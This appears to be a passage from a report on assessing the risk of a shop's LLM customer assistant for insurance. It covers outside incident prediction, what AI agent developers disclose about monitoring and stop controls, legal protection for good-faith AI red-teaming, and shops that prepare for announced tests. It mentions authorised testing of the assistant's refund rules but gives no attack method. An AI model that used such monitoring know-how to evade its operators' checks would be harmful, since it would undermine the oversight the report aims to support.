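Researchers have tested outside assessment on a large scale in ordinary cybersecurity. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only data that anyone could collect from outside the organisations' networks.

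They calculated 258 features for each organisation. Five measured poor management, and one of these was the share of the organisation's websites whose security certificates browsers did not trust. Most of the others came from blacklists of internet addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks. They counted how many of an organisation's addresses appeared on these lists each day over 60 days. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the earlier half of more than 1,000 incident reports and tested it on the later half.

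At one setting, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. It predicted incidents up to a year ahead about as accurately as those within a month. With an example threshold, it would have flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the Target breach, which began with a contractor.

Liu and colleagues measured how long each organisation's bad spells on the blacklists lasted and how often they returned, as signs of how quickly and thoroughly it cleaned up. Together, these two measures carried about twice as much weight in the predictions as the number of blacklisted addresses (0.18 against 0.08 on a scale that adds up to 1). This is the most relevant result for the shop because it means an outsider can see some signs of how an organisation responds to problems, at least when those problems affect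 other people's networks.

A flag from this program has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, not far below that of the agreed test. But incidents are rare. If 1% of organisations have one in the period, a flag raises the probability of an incident from 1% to about 8%, so more than nine in ten flagged organisations would have no incident. Many incidents go unreported, so some flags that look like false alarms may have been correct.

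Fesenko, Harel and colleagues later rebuilt the method with more than ten times as many incidents and found it less accurate (*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, 2026). They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen victim a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing gives 50%. The original method reached 74.4%, and a better classifier raised this to 77.5%. Combining the network data with news articles and podcasts, which may reveal attackers' motives, gave 81.3%. Liu and colleagues did not report an AUC, but their method flagged 90% of victims and 10% of others, which implies an AUC of about 90% or more.

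Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test. Fesenko and colleagues chose non-victims whose names resembled those of victims, and included organisations that had suffered an incident at another time. Their network data was also less precise. They matched organisations to internet addresses automatically, and 15 of the 148 matches they checked were wrong. They measured poor management in December 2024, after many of the incidents used for training, so some owners may have repaired their networks before the measurement.

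The insurer could use such a score to adjust its prior for the shop, but only slightly. The score describes a company's whole network, and a run of false refunds would not put the shop on a spam blacklist. Nobody has published a comparable collection of incidents and daily measurements for LLM applications. Building one would require many more public incident reports with reliable dates.

### What developers of AI agents disclose

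The nearest equivalent is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public sources and developers' comments and tried some products' interfaces, but did not test the agents' behaviour. Seven of them filled in the entries, each covering certain topics for all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry.

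| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A detailed trace of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| A summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |
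| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

Information was scarcest on safety, evaluation and social impact, where the researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, compared with 227 of the 1,350 entries overall. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the survey, had also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

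An assessor has to distinguish between two kinds of blank entry. Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that a feature is absent and "None found" when they could find no public information about it. "None found" therefore reflects what a company publishes more than what controls it has. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some agents marked "None found" may therefore have controls that work well.

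The entries on monitoring also mostly concern what a user can see. An action trace lets a customer follow the agent's work, but does not show whether the developer's staff check the same trace for attacks. A stop button helps a user who has already noticed a problem. These features are still valuable to a business customer because they let the customer do some of the monitoring.

An agent with no known incidents may be safer than one with some, or may just have had less scrutiny. Four of the eight agents with incidents or reported concerns came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the researchers also found to report on safety most thoroughly. These companies' products attract more users and more researchers, so people are more likely to find and publish their faults.

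The shop's assistant is too specialised for the index, but the shop may have built it on a platform the index covers. The 13 business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, holds security certifications and has had a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues add that the business and the platform's provider each control only part of such an agent and can't fully see the other's part. An assessor may therefore need to question both.

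### Permission and legal protection

The insurer's assessor has the shop's permission, but many independent testers have no such agreement. According to Longpre and colleagues, AI companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Fear of suspension or a lawsuit can lead researchers to study safer topics or keep their findings to themselves. Longpre and colleagues also examined the policies of seven leading developers, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none offered comprehensive protection.

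Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer misuse. It defines this research as accessing a computer only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. But dangerous advice from a chatbot may not count as a security flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also does not stop companies from suing researchers.

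In January, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a standard promise to fill this gap (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

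That last limit matters for the shop, whose assistant probably runs on another company's model. The shop can authorise tests of its own refund rules, but it can't waive the model supplier's terms. If the supplier mistakes the test for real abuse, it might suspend the shop's access, which would take the assistant offline for every customer. The assessor should therefore find out whether the supplier also has to agree to the test. The written permission should name the accounts, the permitted actions and the dates, and give the phone number of someone who can confirm it.

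The terms can also restrict what the assessor publishes. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw and to coordinate with the company on when to publish, which gives it time to protect users. An assessor who wants to publish how long a fix took should agree on a latest publication date in advance, because otherwise a slow operator could delay publication.

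Protecting the assessor can also interfere with the test. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies shield good-faith researchers from suspension, either by letting trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts beforehand or by giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Advance authorisation is more convenient for most safety research. But if the shop exempts the assessor's account from its monitoring, the agreed test can no longer show whether the monitoring works. In this case it is better to let the shop suspend the account and restore it afterwards.

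### Operators who perform well only when tested

An operator that has agreed to a test knows one is coming, so it could assign an extra employee to watch refunds that week and return to normal afterwards. The assessor would see a fast, competent reaction, and the insurer would base its price on monitoring that the shop doesn't normally have.

Suppose that 30% of the shops without working controls would prepare in this way and would then make contact as often as a good shop, with probability 0.6. The others would still make contact with probability 0.05. The chance of contact from a shop without working controls rises from 0.05 to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.22, so the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to about 2.8. Contact raises the estimate from 40% to only 65%, and the expected share of the loss is 64% instead of 51%.

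The shop can make its result more credible by not telling the people being tested. One manager could sign the permission and tell nobody in customer support or security. The agreement could allow the test at any time in the next three months, at a random hour of the day or night on any day of the week. Few shops would pay for extra staff for three months to impress an insurer, and one that did would have better monitoring during that time. The manager must still be reachable, so that an employee who notices the claims does not report the assessor to the police.

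The assessor can also give more weight to evidence that the shop had no chance to prepare for. If the shop took an hour last spring to answer an ordinary customer's complaint about a wrong return period, that response counts for more because the shop didn't know an insurer would ask about it. If the response took three weeks instead, the assessor should be suspicious of a reply within minutes during the agreed test.
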